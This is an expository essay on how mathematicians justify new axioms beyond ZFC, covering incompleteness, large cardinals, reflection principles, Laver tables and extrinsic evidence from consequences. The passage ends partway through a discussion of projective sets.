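# How New Mathematical Axioms Are Justified Without Proof

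## New axioms and why they cannot be proved

Mathematicians justify a theorem by deriving it from statements they already accept, and those from others, until they reach axioms, which they accept without proof. One short list of axioms, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), is enough for almost all of present-day mathematics. Since 1931 logicians have known that no such list can settle every mathematical question, and since the 1960s they have known that ZFC leaves open some questions that mathematicians were asking long before anyone suspected a gap. Set theorists have proposed further axioms that would settle many of these. Nobody can prove the new axioms from ZFC, so any reason for accepting them must be of another kind.

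### Formal theories

A formal theory is a set of axioms with mechanical rules of inference, so a machine can check any claimed proof line by line. A theory proves a sentence if the sentence can be derived from the axioms by these rules, and refutes a sentence if it proves the negation. A sentence is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms specify how addition and multiplication work and include induction: if 0 has a property that the language of PA can express, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. ZFC is a theory of sets, and mathematicians can reconstruct numbers, functions and spaces as sets. The picture behind ZFC is that sets form in stages. The first stage, V₀, is empty. Each later stage consists of all the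 subsets of the one before, except that a stage with no immediate predecessor contains everything from the earlier stages. The stages are labeled by ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers: after V₀, V₁, V₂ and the rest come Vω, Vω+1 and so on without end. V is the universe of all sets that appear at some stage. Ordinary mathematics takes place in the early stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals*, the first three infinite stages already cover arithmetic, the real numbers and functions of real numbers.

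A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements, which causes much of the difficulty in justifying new axioms.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel proved both theorems in 1931. The first states that every consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence independent. Koellner notes in *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability* that this version is a later sharpening by J. Barkley Rosser, and that Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. The proof assigns numbers to sentences and proofs, which is possible because they are finite strings of symbols. "n is the number of a proof of sentence m" is then a relation between numbers that a machine can check and arithmetic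 can express, so sentences about provability become sentences about numbers. Gödel used this coding to build a sentence that is true if and only if the theory does not prove it.

The same coding yields, for any formal theory T, an arithmetical sentence Con(T) that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T. The second theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T). One can add Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency, and the same is true after every further addition. Even a proof of Con(T) in T would not show that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

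### Claims that one counterexample would refute

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite search can settle the question for any single even number; for example, 100 is 3 plus 97. Logicians call a sentence Π1 if it has this form, meaning that every natural number has some property a machine can check. One counterexample would refute such a sentence, but no finite number of confirmed cases would prove it. Con(T) is also a Π1 sentence, because it means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T, and a machine can check this for each number.

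Π1 sentences are special because a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic proves no false ones. Suppose such a theory T proves that every number has the property P, but some number k lacks it. Checking that k lacks P is a finite computation, and basic arithmetic is enough to turn any finite computation into a formal proof, step by step. So T proves that k lacks P. But T also proves that k has P, since it proves that every number does. T is therefore inconsistent.

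If a theory that posits enormous infinite sets proved Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematician would need only the theory's consistency, not the existence of those sets, to conclude that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The same reasoning shows that an independent Π1 sentence must be true, because a false one would have a counterexample and the theory would refute it. Koellner uses this against anyone who doubts Con(PA) while citing it as a case of incompleteness, since Con(PA) must be true if it is independent of PA.

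The guarantee does not extend to sentences that assert the existence of a number. Assume PA is consistent. By the second theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA gives a consistent theory. Yet this theory proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. For each particular number 0, 1, 2, and so on, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. Showing that a new axiom is consistent therefore does not show that it is true.

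In set theory, independence is often less informative. Cantor's continuum hypothesis (CH) says that every infinite set of real numbers can be matched one-to-one with either the natural numbers or all the real numbers. In 1938 Gödel built an inner model, a class inside V that contains all the ordinals and satisfies the axioms of set theory. He called the model L and its members the constructible sets. L grows in stages as V does, but each new stage adds only the subsets that are definable from the stage before. CH holds in L, so ZFC cannot refute CH if ZFC is consistent. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method of adding new sets to a model of set theory, and used it to make CH false, so ZFC cannot prove CH either. CH is not a Π1 sentence, and its independence gives no hint whether it is true. The same two methods show that ZFC does not settle whether V = L, that is, whether every set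 is constructible.

### Consistency strength

Logicians compare theories by their consistency strength. A theory T is at least as strong as S when a weak base theory proves that, if T is consistent, so is S. The two are equiconsistent if each is at least as strong as the other. By the second incompleteness theorem, adding to a sound theory T the statement that T is consistent gives a strictly stronger theory. ZFC, ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH are all equiconsistent. The last two contradict each other, so two theories can be equiconsistent without both being true.

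Other independent statements do add strength. The projective sets are the sets of real numbers obtained from closed sets by taking projections and complements finitely many times. Analysts of the early twentieth century wanted to know whether all of them are Lebesgue measurable, meaning that each has a well-behaved length. Adding the answer "no" to ZFC gives a theory equiconsistent with ZFC, but adding "yes" gives a strictly stronger theory, with exactly the strength of ZFC plus the smallest of the standard large cardinals.

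Strength also has a concrete meaning in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a closely related ordering, in which a theory T₁ is at or below a theory T₂ if some translation turns every theorem of T₁ into a theorem of T₂. For the theories it considers, this holds exactly when T₂ proves every Π1 sentence that T₁ proves. A theory higher in the order therefore proves more Π1 sentences, which are claims of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture.

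### Large cardinals

A cardinal is a number that measures the size of a set, finite or infinite. Srivastava (2022), in *The Landscape of Large Cardinals*, defines a large cardinal as one whose existence, if assumed, is enough to prove ZFC consistent. A large cardinal axiom asserts that a particular kind of large cardinal exists.

An *inaccessible* cardinal κ is an uncountable cardinal that cannot be reached from below by the usual operations. A set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and the union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is smaller than κ. The smallest infinite cardinal also cannot be reached from the finite numbers in these ways, but it is countable.

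If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. If κ is inaccessible, the stage Vκ satisfies every axiom of ZFC. The power set axiom holds there because the subsets of a set in Vκ all appear before stage κ. Replacement, the axiom that the values of a function defined on a set form a set, holds because a set in Vκ has fewer than κ members, too few for their values to appear at stages arbitrarily close to κ. So Vκ is a model of ZFC. A theory with a model is consistent, because everything that follows from its axioms is true in the model and a contradiction cannot be. ZFC with an inaccessible therefore proves that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC alone proved that an inaccessible exists, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

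The position is worse than with CH. Gödel and Cohen proved that if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when either CH or its negation is added. Suppose ZFC could prove the same about adding an inaccessible. ZFC with an inaccessible proves Con(ZFC), as just shown, so it would also prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. A proof in ZFC therefore cannot justify even the belief that the new axiom is harmless.

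The definitions of the larger cardinals use elementary embeddings. An elementary embedding j from V to an inner model M sends each set a to a set j(a) so that a statement is true of a in V exactly when it is true of j(a) in M. If j moves anything, it moves some ordinal, and the least ordinal it moves is its critical point. A *measurable* cardinal is the critical point of such an embedding. This definition makes measurable cardinals far larger than the smallest inaccessible. A measurable κ is inaccessible, and M agrees with V about the subsets of Vκ, so κ is also inaccessible in M. Since κ lies below j(κ), M has an inaccessible below j(κ). By elementarity, V has an inaccessible below κ. The smallest inaccessible is therefore never measurable, and repeating the argument shows that a great many inaccessibles lie below any measurable cardinal. Dana Scott showed in 1961 that V = L is false if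 a measurable cardinal exists.

Stronger axioms require M to resemble V more closely. A *Woodin* cardinal is an inaccessible κ such that, for every subset A of Vκ, some smaller cardinal has the following property: for any height below κ, it is the critical point of an embedding that preserves A, and whose target model agrees with V, up to that height. A cardinal κ is *supercompact* if for every larger γ there is an embedding with critical point κ that sends κ above γ and whose target M contains every sequence of length γ of members of M. The natural end of the series would be an embedding of V into itself. William Reinhardt proposed the existence of such an embedding as an axiom, but Kenneth Kunen soon proved that it contradicts ZFC.

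### Intrinsic and extrinsic justification

Gödel distinguished two kinds of support for an axiom in an essay on the continuum problem, published in 1947 and revised in 1964. Intrinsic justification comes from the concept that the axiom is about. In set theory, this is the iterative concept of set, on which sets form in stages. Gödel held that axioms for inaccessible cardinals, and for the somewhat larger Mahlo cardinals, "only unfold the content of the concept of set". Extrinsic justification comes from an axiom's consequences and its relations to other results, which Gödel summed up as its success. Koellner (2008), in *On Reflection Principles*, observes that an intrinsically justified axiom need not be self-evident, since the route from the concept may be long, but that the support is meant to be conclusive as long as the concept holds up. Some philosophers accept only intrinsic justification.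 William Tait, whom Koellner quotes, compares adopting a set-theoretic axiom for its success to adding points at infinity to Euclidean space because they are useful.

### How far the concept of set reaches

People who try to justify large cardinals from the concept of set mostly rely on set-theoretic reflection principles. (In proof theory, a reflection principle is instead the statement that whatever a given theory proves is true.) The idea is that the universe of sets, V, is too vast for any description to single it out. So if a statement is true in V, it must already be true in some stage Vα, since otherwise it would distinguish V from every stage below it. For statements only about sets, this is a theorem of ZFC. It becomes a new axiom when the statements can also be about classes, which are collections of sets that can be too large to be sets themselves. "The ordinals form an inaccessible"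 is then a true statement about V, so it is true in some Vκ, and κ is inaccessible. Reflecting the statement that the ordinals form an inaccessible greater than κ gives a second inaccessible. Continuing this way gives endless inaccessibles, then Mahlo cardinals and larger ones.

Even this is disputed because of the classes. If V is a finished totality, we can describe it, but no sets exist beyond it to serve as the classes. If V is never finished, we only ever have some stage Vα. Classes over Vα are unproblematic, but it is hard to explain why Vα should reflect. Ralf Schindler argued in 1994 that the weakest reflection principle to yield large cardinals needs impredicative classes, whose definitions refer to all classes, and that no one has good philosophical grounds for believing in them. In *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection* (2023), Bagaria and Ternullo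 largely agree with Schindler. In their view, the iterative concept alone does not seem to justify even an inaccessible cardinal, though they think richer ideas about the universe may.

Reinhardt noticed that reflection leads to a contradiction if the reflected statement can mention a particular collection of classes, which is the obvious way to strengthen reflection once classes are accepted. Let A be the collection that contains, for each ordinal α, the class of all ordinals below α. Every member of A is bounded, meaning that some ordinal lies above everything in it. This is true in V, so by reflection it should hold in some Vβ, where each class is replaced by its part inside Vβ. But the class of ordinals below β is a member of A, and it contains every ordinal in Vβ. It is therefore unbounded there, so the statement fails at every β.

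Tait tried to save the approach by allowing only positive formulas to reflect, which excludes saying that a class is not in a collection or that two classes differ. Koellner then proved that the remaining principles are consistent if "for all" ranges over nothing higher than classes, provided that a certain cardinal κ(ω) exists, but inconsistent if it may range over all collections of classes. Koellner also tried a compromise in which "for all" ranges over only the collections that are closed in a topological sense. The resulting principles are weak again, and the smallest natural step beyond the closed collections makes them inconsistent.

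The Erdős cardinal κ(ω) is the least κ such that, however one colours the finite subsets of κ with two colours, there is an infinite subset X of κ in which any two finite subsets of the same size have the same colour. It is larger than the first inaccessible but far below a measurable cardinal, and it is compatible with V = L. So the consistent principles in Koellner's classification cannot refute V = L or prove the existence of measurable, Woodin or supercompact cardinals. Koellner does not claim a theorem that all reflection principles are weak, because nobody has a precise definition of "reflection principle" and one could probably surpass any proposed definition by reflecting on it in turn. Koellner instead challenged others to find a reflection principle that has intrinsic justification and goes beyond κ(ω).

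*A Strong Reflection Principle* (Roberts, 2017) proposes a reflection principle designed to avoid the contradictions that arise from cutting classes down to fit inside Vα. It leaves the classes whole and says that whatever is true of all the entities of some kind is also true in a collection of them no larger than a set. For statements about sets and classes alone, the principle, with two natural additions, is equivalent to Paul Bernays's standard reflection principle. When the language also has a predicate for truth, the principle implies that there are endlessly many 1-extendible cardinals, which are stronger than Woodin cardinals. It is consistent if there is a 2-extendible cardinal.

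It is harder to say whether the principle has intrinsic justification. Roberts argues that it is on a par with Bernays's principle, since it is unclear that any interesting notion of intrinsic justification would admit Bernays's principle and exclude the new one. But Roberts concedes that the usual argument for Bernays's principle, that the stages go on long enough for any truth to hold at one of them, applies just as well to the inconsistent versions. Parity therefore gives the new principle only modest support, and a sceptic can use it to argue that Bernays's principle is less justified instead.

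McCallum (2014), in *Intrinsic Justifications for Large-Cardinal Axioms*, takes this approach further, describing two similar families of reflection principles that differ in which formulas may reflect and in what they may reflect to. One family stops short of κ(ω), as Koellner predicted, and the other reaches supercompact cardinals. McCallum regards both stopping points as defensible. *All Large-Cardinal Axioms Not Known to Be Inconsistent with ZFC Are Justified* (McCallum, 2017) extends the method to practically everything short of Kunen's contradiction. But McCallum acknowledges in the 2014 paper that anyone who justifies reflection principles this way needs some extrinsic evidence that they are consistent, since plausible ones have turned out contradictory. If such evidence is needed to separate the good principles from the bad, the concept of set is not enough to justify them by itself.

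Bagaria and Ternullo object that nothing in the iterative concept justifies the restrictions that Tait and McCallum rely on. They prefer a different family of principles, structural reflection. In *Large Cardinals as Principles of Structural Reflection*, Bagaria (2021) surveys results showing that forms of structural reflection are equivalent to well-known large cardinal axioms in every region of the hierarchy. This unification is impressive, but Bagaria and Ternullo claim only that structural reflection is intrinsically justified if strong reflection principles in general are. By contrast, Barton (2017) argues in *Large cardinals and the iterative conception of set* that if forming all possible subsets takes priority over adding further stages, several ways of making the universe as full as possible support the view that large cardinal axioms are consistent but false.

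Koellner is not optimistic that a deeper analysis of the concept of set will close the gap. Koellner does think there is a strong case against V = L and for new theorems about projective sets, but that case is extrinsic.

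## Evidence from an axiom's consequences

Mathematicians usually believe a theorem because they believe the axioms behind it. In a 1907 lecture, *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*, Bertrand Russell argued that in the foundations of mathematics, people often believe the premises because they believe the consequences. Everyone is more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than of the logical principles logicians use to derive it. People believe those principles because obvious truths follow from them and no known falsehood does, much as physicists come to believe a general law. Russell had reason to distrust premises that merely look obvious, because in 1901 he had found a contradiction in the principle that every property determines a set.

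Ernst Zermelo used a related argument for the axiom of choice, which says that for any family of nonempty sets, some function picks one member from each. In 1904 he used the axiom to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that every nonempty subset has a first member. Critics objected that the axiom gives no rule for making the choices. *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi 2020) quotes his 1908 reply, in which he pointed out that mathematicians in many fields had long used the axiom successfully without stating it. He thought such wide use "can be explained only by its self-evidence". But self-evidence is partly subjective, so he also asked whether mathematics needs the axiom, and listed seven theorems and problems that he believed nobody could handle without it. One is the theorem that a countable union of countable sets is countable.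 It needs some form of choice, but choice for countable families is enough, so the theorem gives no reason to accept the full axiom.

Gödel's criterion of success is broader. *The hidden use of new axioms* (Kant, 2023) quotes the 1947 version at length. Gödel's example is the axioms for the real numbers, which some mathematicians rejected. Number theorists had used real analysis to prove theorems about whole numbers, and later confirmed some of those theorems by elementary methods. Gödel imagined axioms that had so many confirmed consequences, and provided such powerful methods for solving problems, that mathematicians would have to accept them as physicists accept a well-established theory.

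### Four kinds of success

Gödel's description combines several criteria, and an axiom can meet some without meeting others. A verifiable consequence is one that mathematicians can also establish without the new axiom. Gödel wanted the axiom to make the proofs of such consequences simpler and easier to find. He also wanted it to provide new methods and solutions to problems that the old methods had not solved.

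Solving an open problem does not test a new axiom if the older axioms leave the problem undecided. V = L implies the continuum hypothesis, but ZFC does not decide the hypothesis, so this result cannot be checked against ZFC. A new method may be valuable even if the axiom that inspired it is false.

Shorter proofs are an even weaker sign of truth, because false axioms also shorten proofs. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved this in 1971. Let T be PA or ZFC, assume T is consistent, and let A be any sentence independent of T, whether true or false. Adding A shortens the proofs of some sentences that T already proves, and no computable function bounds how much shorter they become. Suppose there were such a bound. For any sentence S, the sentence "A or S" has a short proof from A, and a machine can compute its length. If T alone also proved "A or S", the machine could use the bound to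 compute a maximum length for T's shortest proof, then check every candidate up to that length. But T proves "A or S" exactly when T with the negation of A proves S. The machine could therefore decide which sentences T with the negation of A proves, which is impossible for a consistent theory that contains arithmetic.

The same argument works for the negation of A. So if PA is consistent, Con(PA) and its negation each shorten some proofs in PA enormously, even though the negation is false.

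### Laver tables

Under the large cardinal axiom I3, for some λ, the stage Vλ has an elementary embedding into itself that moves at least one set. I3 is one of the rank-into-rank axioms, which are just weak enough to avoid Kunen's contradiction. While studying such embeddings, Richard Laver found a family of finite tables that anyone can compute by hand.

Aguilera and Iannella (2026), in *Non-dyadic Laver algebras*, define the operation as follows. Let N be a power of 2. The table of size N gives a value a ⋆ b for all numbers a and b from 1 to N, according to two rules:

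- a ⋆ 1 = a + 1 if a is less than N, and N ⋆ 1 = 1.
- a ⋆ (b + 1) = (a ⋆ b) ⋆ (a ⋆ 1) if b is less than N.

For N = 4, the rules give 4 ⋆ 1 = 1, then 4 ⋆ 2 = 1 ⋆ 1 = 2, and the rest of the last row follows in the same way. The other rows follow from the bottom up. In row 2, for example, 2 ⋆ 1 = 3, 2 ⋆ 2 = 3 ⋆ 3 = 4, and 2 ⋆ 3 = 4 ⋆ 3 = 3.

| a ⋆ b | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
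| a = 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| a = 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| a = 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| a = 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The operation satisfies the left-distributive law, a ⋆ (b ⋆ c) = (a ⋆ b) ⋆ (a ⋆ c). Each row repeats a rising block of numbers that ends in N, and the block's length is the row's period. The first row above has period 2. For tables of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the first-row periods are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8, 16.

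Each table determines the one half its size. In the table of size 16 in *Laver's results and low-dimensional topology* (2014), the first row repeats 2, 12, 14, 16. Subtracting 8 from each number above 8 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, the first row of the table of size 8. From one table to the next, the first-row period either stays the same or doubles. The question is whether it grows without bound.

### Why the axiom implies unbounded periods

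An embedding j of Vλ into itself acts on the sets in Vλ. The embedding is too large to belong to Vλ, but its restriction to any earlier stage does belong. Applying j to all these restrictions and joining the results gives another embedding, j(j). Any two embeddings k and l of Vλ into itself combine in the same way to give k(l). Elementary embeddings preserve true statements, so if k(l) = m, then j(k)(j(l)) = j(m). Replacing m with k(l) gives the left-distributive law again, j(k(l)) = j(k)(j(l)).

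Repeated application, starting from j, produces infinitely many embeddings. Their critical points can all be listed in increasing order as an infinite sequence γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, …, so only finitely many lie below any given one. Laver proved that if one ignores what the embeddings do from γₙ upward, exactly 2ⁿ different ones remain, and application combines them just as ⋆ combines the numbers in the table of size 2ⁿ. The theorem, which appears in *A free two-generated left distributive algebra of elementary embeddings* (2025), matches 1 with j, 2ᵐ with an embedding whose critical point is γₘ, and the largest number, N = 2ⁿ, with embeddings that move nothing below γₙ.

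If b stands for the embedding k, the first row reaches N at column b when j(k) moves nothing below γₙ. Since j sends the critical point of k to the critical point of j(k), the first-row period is 2ᵐ, where m is the smallest number for which j(γₘ) is at least γₙ. For any m, j(γₘ) is also the critical point of an embedding in the collection, so it equals some γᵣ. The period in the table of size 2ʳ⁺¹ must then be greater than 2ᵐ, so the periods have no upper bound. For example, j sends γ₂ to γ₄, so the period is still 4 in the table of size 16 but must be greater than 4 in the table of size 32, where it is 8.

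*Notes on Laver Tables* (Qi, 2025) gives a lower bound implying that the first table with period 32 has size 2ⁿ for some n greater than Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits. No computer will reach a table that large, so someone who relied on computation alone would conclude that the periods stop at 16.

When Aguilera and Iannella reviewed the question in October 2026, nobody had proved without I3 that the periods grow forever. Qi also knows of no theory weaker than ZFC with I3 that suffices. The theories known to be too weak are much weaker than that. Randall Dougherty and Thomas Jech showed that primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA, cannot prove the result. In *Critical points in an algebra of elementary embeddings*, Dougherty hoped that someone would extend this to PA itself. Qi did so about three decades later, by showing that the table size needed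 for a given period grows faster than any computable function that PA can prove to be defined everywhere. A team at Peking University formalized Qi's main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. A proof that the periods grow forever therefore needs more than PA, but ZFC might still be enough. According to *Generalizations of Laver tables* (2018), some other theorems about the tables follow from axioms slightly weaker than I3.

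The growth of the periods is therefore not yet a verified consequence. It also does not follow from the consistency of ZFC with I3. That some table has period 32 is a claim that a number exists, and a consistent theory can prove false claims of this form, so believing it because of I3 requires trusting more than the axiom's consistency.

### The word problem

Laver also used I3 to solve a word problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether two given terms are equivalent. The terms are built from one letter and one operation, such as x(xx) and (xx)(xx). Two terms are equivalent if repeated use of the left-distributive law, in either direction, turns one into the other.

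A term s precedes a term t if t is equivalent to s(t₁)(t₂)...(tₙ) for some terms t₁ to tₙ. For any two terms, either they are equivalent or one precedes the other. An algorithm can therefore search through all possible rewritings until it finds one of these outcomes. Its answer is reliable only if the outcomes exclude one another, which requires that no term precede itself. Laver derived this from I3, as *Free Left Distributive Algebras and a Canonical Extension* (2026) recounts. If a term preceded itself, replacing x by j throughout would give an embedding k equal to k(k₁)(k₂)...(kₙ) for some embeddings k₁ to kₙ, but no such embeddings exist.

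For a while, the only known proof that an algorithm for comparing finite strings was correct assumed an enormous infinite cardinal. Patrick Dehornoy later proved in ZFC alone that no term precedes itself, using braids, which are patterns of crossing strands, in place of embeddings. He compared set theory's role here to that of physics when it provides evidence for a statement that mathematicians later prove. Barton and colleagues treat the episode as a successful prediction.

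But the prediction was less risky than it sounds. If a term preceded itself, a finite chain of rewritings would show it, and a machine could check that chain. "No term precedes itself" is therefore a Π1 sentence, like Goldbach's conjecture, so Laver's conclusion had to be true as long as ZFC with I3 is consistent, even if I3 itself is false.

Dehornoy's proof does not settle the question about periods. Philippe Biane explains in *Laver tables and combinatorics* (2018) that the first-row periods grow without bound if and only if the tables together distinguish all elements of the free algebra, meaning that any two terms that are not equivalent take different values in some table when x is 1. No one has yet proved without I3 that the tables do this.

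### Statements designed to need large cardinals

Laver came across the tables while studying something else, but Harvey Friedman has deliberately searched for simple statements that nobody can prove without large cardinals. *Finite functions and the necessary use of large cardinals* (Friedman, 1998) contains combinatorial statements about finite sets of whole numbers that follow from large cardinal axioms but not from ZFC.

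One of Friedman's later statements, Proposition A, is easier to write down, though it involves infinite sets of natural numbers. It concerns functions that take a fixed number of natural numbers as input and give one as output. The output must lie between c and d times the largest input, with finitely many exceptions, for some constants c and d greater than 1. Write f[A] for the set of outputs of f when all the inputs come from A. Proposition A says that for any two such functions f and g, there are infinite sets A, B and C of natural numbers for which:

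- A and f[A] have no common members, nor do C and g[B], and every member of A or f[A] is in C or g[B].
- A and f[B] have no common members, nor do C and g[C], and every member of A or f[B] is in C or g[C].

Friedman proved Proposition A from Mahlo cardinals of every finite order, which are far smaller than measurable cardinals. He also proved, in a weak base theory, that Proposition A is equivalent to the claim that ZFC with these cardinals proves no false sentence asserting that a number with some checkable property exists. Proposition A therefore implies Con(ZFC), so ZFC cannot prove Proposition A unless ZFC is inconsistent.

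Such statements are not verifiable consequences in Gödel's sense, because they cannot be proved without new axioms. They show that large cardinals matter for questions about ordinary numbers, and that someone who rejects the axioms must leave some of these questions open. They would be evidence for the axioms only if there were independent reasons to believe the statements, and Friedman chose them for their strength rather than their plausibility.

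### Axioms that disappear from the final proof

Kant studied a way of using axioms that published papers rarely reveal. A set theorist who expects ZFC to settle some statement S first proves S with the help of a stronger axiom. This suggests that ZFC proves S rather than its negation, so the set theorist then looks for a proof without the axiom. Kant calls this hidden use. It saves time, because without this hint a researcher may have to alternate between trying to prove a statement and trying to refute it. One interviewee described trying to prove a statement on even calendar days and to refute it on odd ones.

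The evidence comes from Kant's interviews with 28 professional set theorists between 2017 and 2019. Kant invited 45 and estimates that the 28 make up about 8% of the field. The participants covered all the main research areas of set theory, but all but two worked in Europe or the United States. All had held permanent professorships, so younger researchers are missing. Eleven thought set theory should settle more questions than ZFC does, eleven were content with many possible universes or axiom systems, and Kant did not place the other six in either group.

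Of the 28, 23 used large cardinal axioms in their research, and none expressed doubt that these axioms are consistent. Only two described the hidden use of large cardinals, so the study shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

Kant's published examples are cases where the earlier proof also appeared in print. One is Borel determinacy. Another concerns Cichoń's diagram, a chart of infinite cardinals that lie between the smallest uncountable cardinal and the number of real numbers. ZFC proves that two of the entries equal others. In 2019 Martin Goldstern, Jakob Kellner and Saharon Shelah used four very large cardinals to prove it consistent that the remaining entries are all different. They already suspected that the large cardinals were unnecessary, and in 2022 they and Diego Mejía published a proof without them.

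### What a verified consequence can test

Kant argues that each successful hidden use gives people who want to extend ZFC an extrinsic reason to believe the axiom. The strength of that reason is limited, because any axiom consistent with ZFC, whether true or false, agrees with ZFC on every question ZFC can settle. Let A be such an axiom, and suppose ZFC with A proves a statement S that ZFC alone can prove or refute. If ZFC refuted S, then ZFC with A would prove both S and its negation, which is impossible because A is consistent with ZFC. So ZFC proves S.

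V = L and the existence of a measurable cardinal contradict each other, yet if each is consistent with ZFC, every consequence of either that ZFC can check is correct. The same reasoning applies to PA with the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, the extra axiom is false, but every consequence that PA can check is correct. Verified consequences can make it more likely that an axiom is consistent, but they do not favour a true axiom over one that is false and consistent.

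Mathematicians also see a selected sample of the evidence. They work out the consequences that interest them, and a hidden use of the axiom in a proof counts as a success only if someone later proves the same result without it. If the result can't be proved without the axiom, they classify it as independent of the other axioms and don't count it against the axiom.

### When a consequence does not give back the axiom

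The Partition Principle, an item on Zermelo's 1908 list, shows another limit of arguing from consequences. Under this principle, if a set M is divided into nonempty parts that do not overlap, there are no more parts than members of M. More exactly, some function assigns a different member of M to each part. This follows at once from the axiom of choice, since one can pick a member from each part. For over a century nobody knew whether the Partition Principle implies the axiom of choice.

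In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and released a manuscript along with Lean code. If ZF is consistent, it therefore has a model in which the Partition Principle holds but some family of nonempty sets has no choice function. Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, criticizes the manuscript as muddled and declines to work through it, but does not point to an error in the proof.

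A mathematician who is certain of the Partition Principle cannot infer the axiom of choice from it. Zermelo was right that the other axioms do not prove the principle, but it needs less than full choice. Another item on the list, that a product of nonempty sets is never empty, restates the axiom of choice, because a member of the product is a choice function. Anyone who accepts this consequence has already accepted the axiom. Russell's method identifies a premise uniquely only when the consequences, together with the background theory, imply the premise. Otherwise some weaker premise explains them equally well.

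### Is there a clear line between intrinsic and extrinsic?

Barton and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of justification are separate enough for either to take priority. Mathematicians cannot choose between axioms by success alone, because nearly every proposed axiom is successful in some way. For example, V = L settles the continuum hypothesis and many other questions. The full axiom of determinacy, which covers games on every set of real numbers, makes all such sets well behaved but contradicts the axiom of choice. The philosopher of mathematics Penelope Maddy has tried to make the notion of success more precise by appealing to mathematical depth, which she regards as objective. In reply, Barton and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein in which mathematicians disagreed widely when rating a single proof, whatever their field or career stage.

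Appeals to the concept of set are no easier to settle, because there are several concepts of set. If sets are collections that are not too big, replacement is natural but the power set axiom is doubtful. The power set axiom is natural on the view that sets form in stages, which makes replacement harder to justify.

The two kinds of support also mix in practice. Zermelo took the success of the axiom of choice as a sign that it was self-evident. Gödel thought that V = L conflicts with the concept of set because it keeps the universe as small as possible. Scott's theorem that V = L excludes measurable cardinals then gave set theorists a second reason to reject it. Barton and colleagues accept that an axiom is distinct from its consequences, but they deny that one can say how much of the support comes from each.

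They propose that set theorists accept an axiom when it best explains the mathematics they already have. This lets them answer the obvious objection that a stronger axiom is superfluous if ZFC already proves the result it predicts. They reply that the stronger axiom may still be simpler in its ideas, because it gives many separate facts a single explanation.

This explanatory standard suits Laver's work better than a count of verified theorems does. Any consistent axiom would have passed the verification test, but few would have led anyone to the tables or the algorithm. Explanation is hard to measure, though, and Barton and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians disagree about which proofs are explanatory as much as they do about which are deep. An explanation can also be replaced by one that needs weaker assumptions. Dehornoy's braids now account for the word problem without any large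 cardinal, but I3 is still the only known explanation of the unbounded periods.

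## The case for projective determinacy and Woodin cardinals

Set theorists have a much stronger case for Woodin cardinals than for I3, which explains a fact about finite tables. Woodin cardinals settle a family of old questions about the real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) presents this case as the strongest current example of extrinsic justification. The case also involves projective determinacy, an axiom about infinite games that does not mention large cardinals.

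### What ZFC leaves open about projective sets

In this field a real number is usually an infinite sequence of natural numbers. The projection of a set B of pairs of reals is the set of all x such that (x, y) is in B for some y, like the shadow of a plane figure on a line. The projective sets form levels. Level 1 consists of the projections of closed sets, called analytic sets, and their complements. Level 2 consists of the projections of complements of analytic sets, and the complements of those projections. Each later level comes from the one before in the same way. The Borel sets, built from closed sets by repeated countable unions and intersections, all belong to level 1.

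Analysts regard a set of reals as well behaved if it has three regularity properties: Lebesgue measurability, the property of Baire, and the perfect set property. A set has the property of Baire if it differs from some open set only by a countable union of nowhere dense sets. It has the perfect set property if it is countable or has a perfect subset, which is a nonempty closed set without isolated points. Every perfect set is as large as the set of all reals, so a set with the perfect set property cannot be a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis. The axiom of choice implies that there are sets without these properties, but it does not define any particular one. Analysts therefore hoped that every set they could define had all three properties.

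In 1917 Nikolai Luzin and Mikhail Suslin proved that every analytic set has all three properties, but they could not get much further. Koellner quotes Luzin as saying in 1925 that "one does not know and one will never know" whether all projective sets are measurable.

Gödel's model L explains the difficulty. If V = L, some well-ordering of the reals is a level-2 set and gives each real only countably many predecessors. Let W be the set of pairs (x, y) of reals between 0 and 1 for which x comes before y. For a fixed y, only countably many x come before y, so that slice of W has length 0. For a fixed x, all but countably many y come after x, so that slice has length 1. If W were measurable, adding up the slices in either direction would give the same area, but one direction gives 0 and the other gives 1. So W is projective but not measurable. V = L also implies that the complement of some level-1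 set is uncountable but has no perfect subset.

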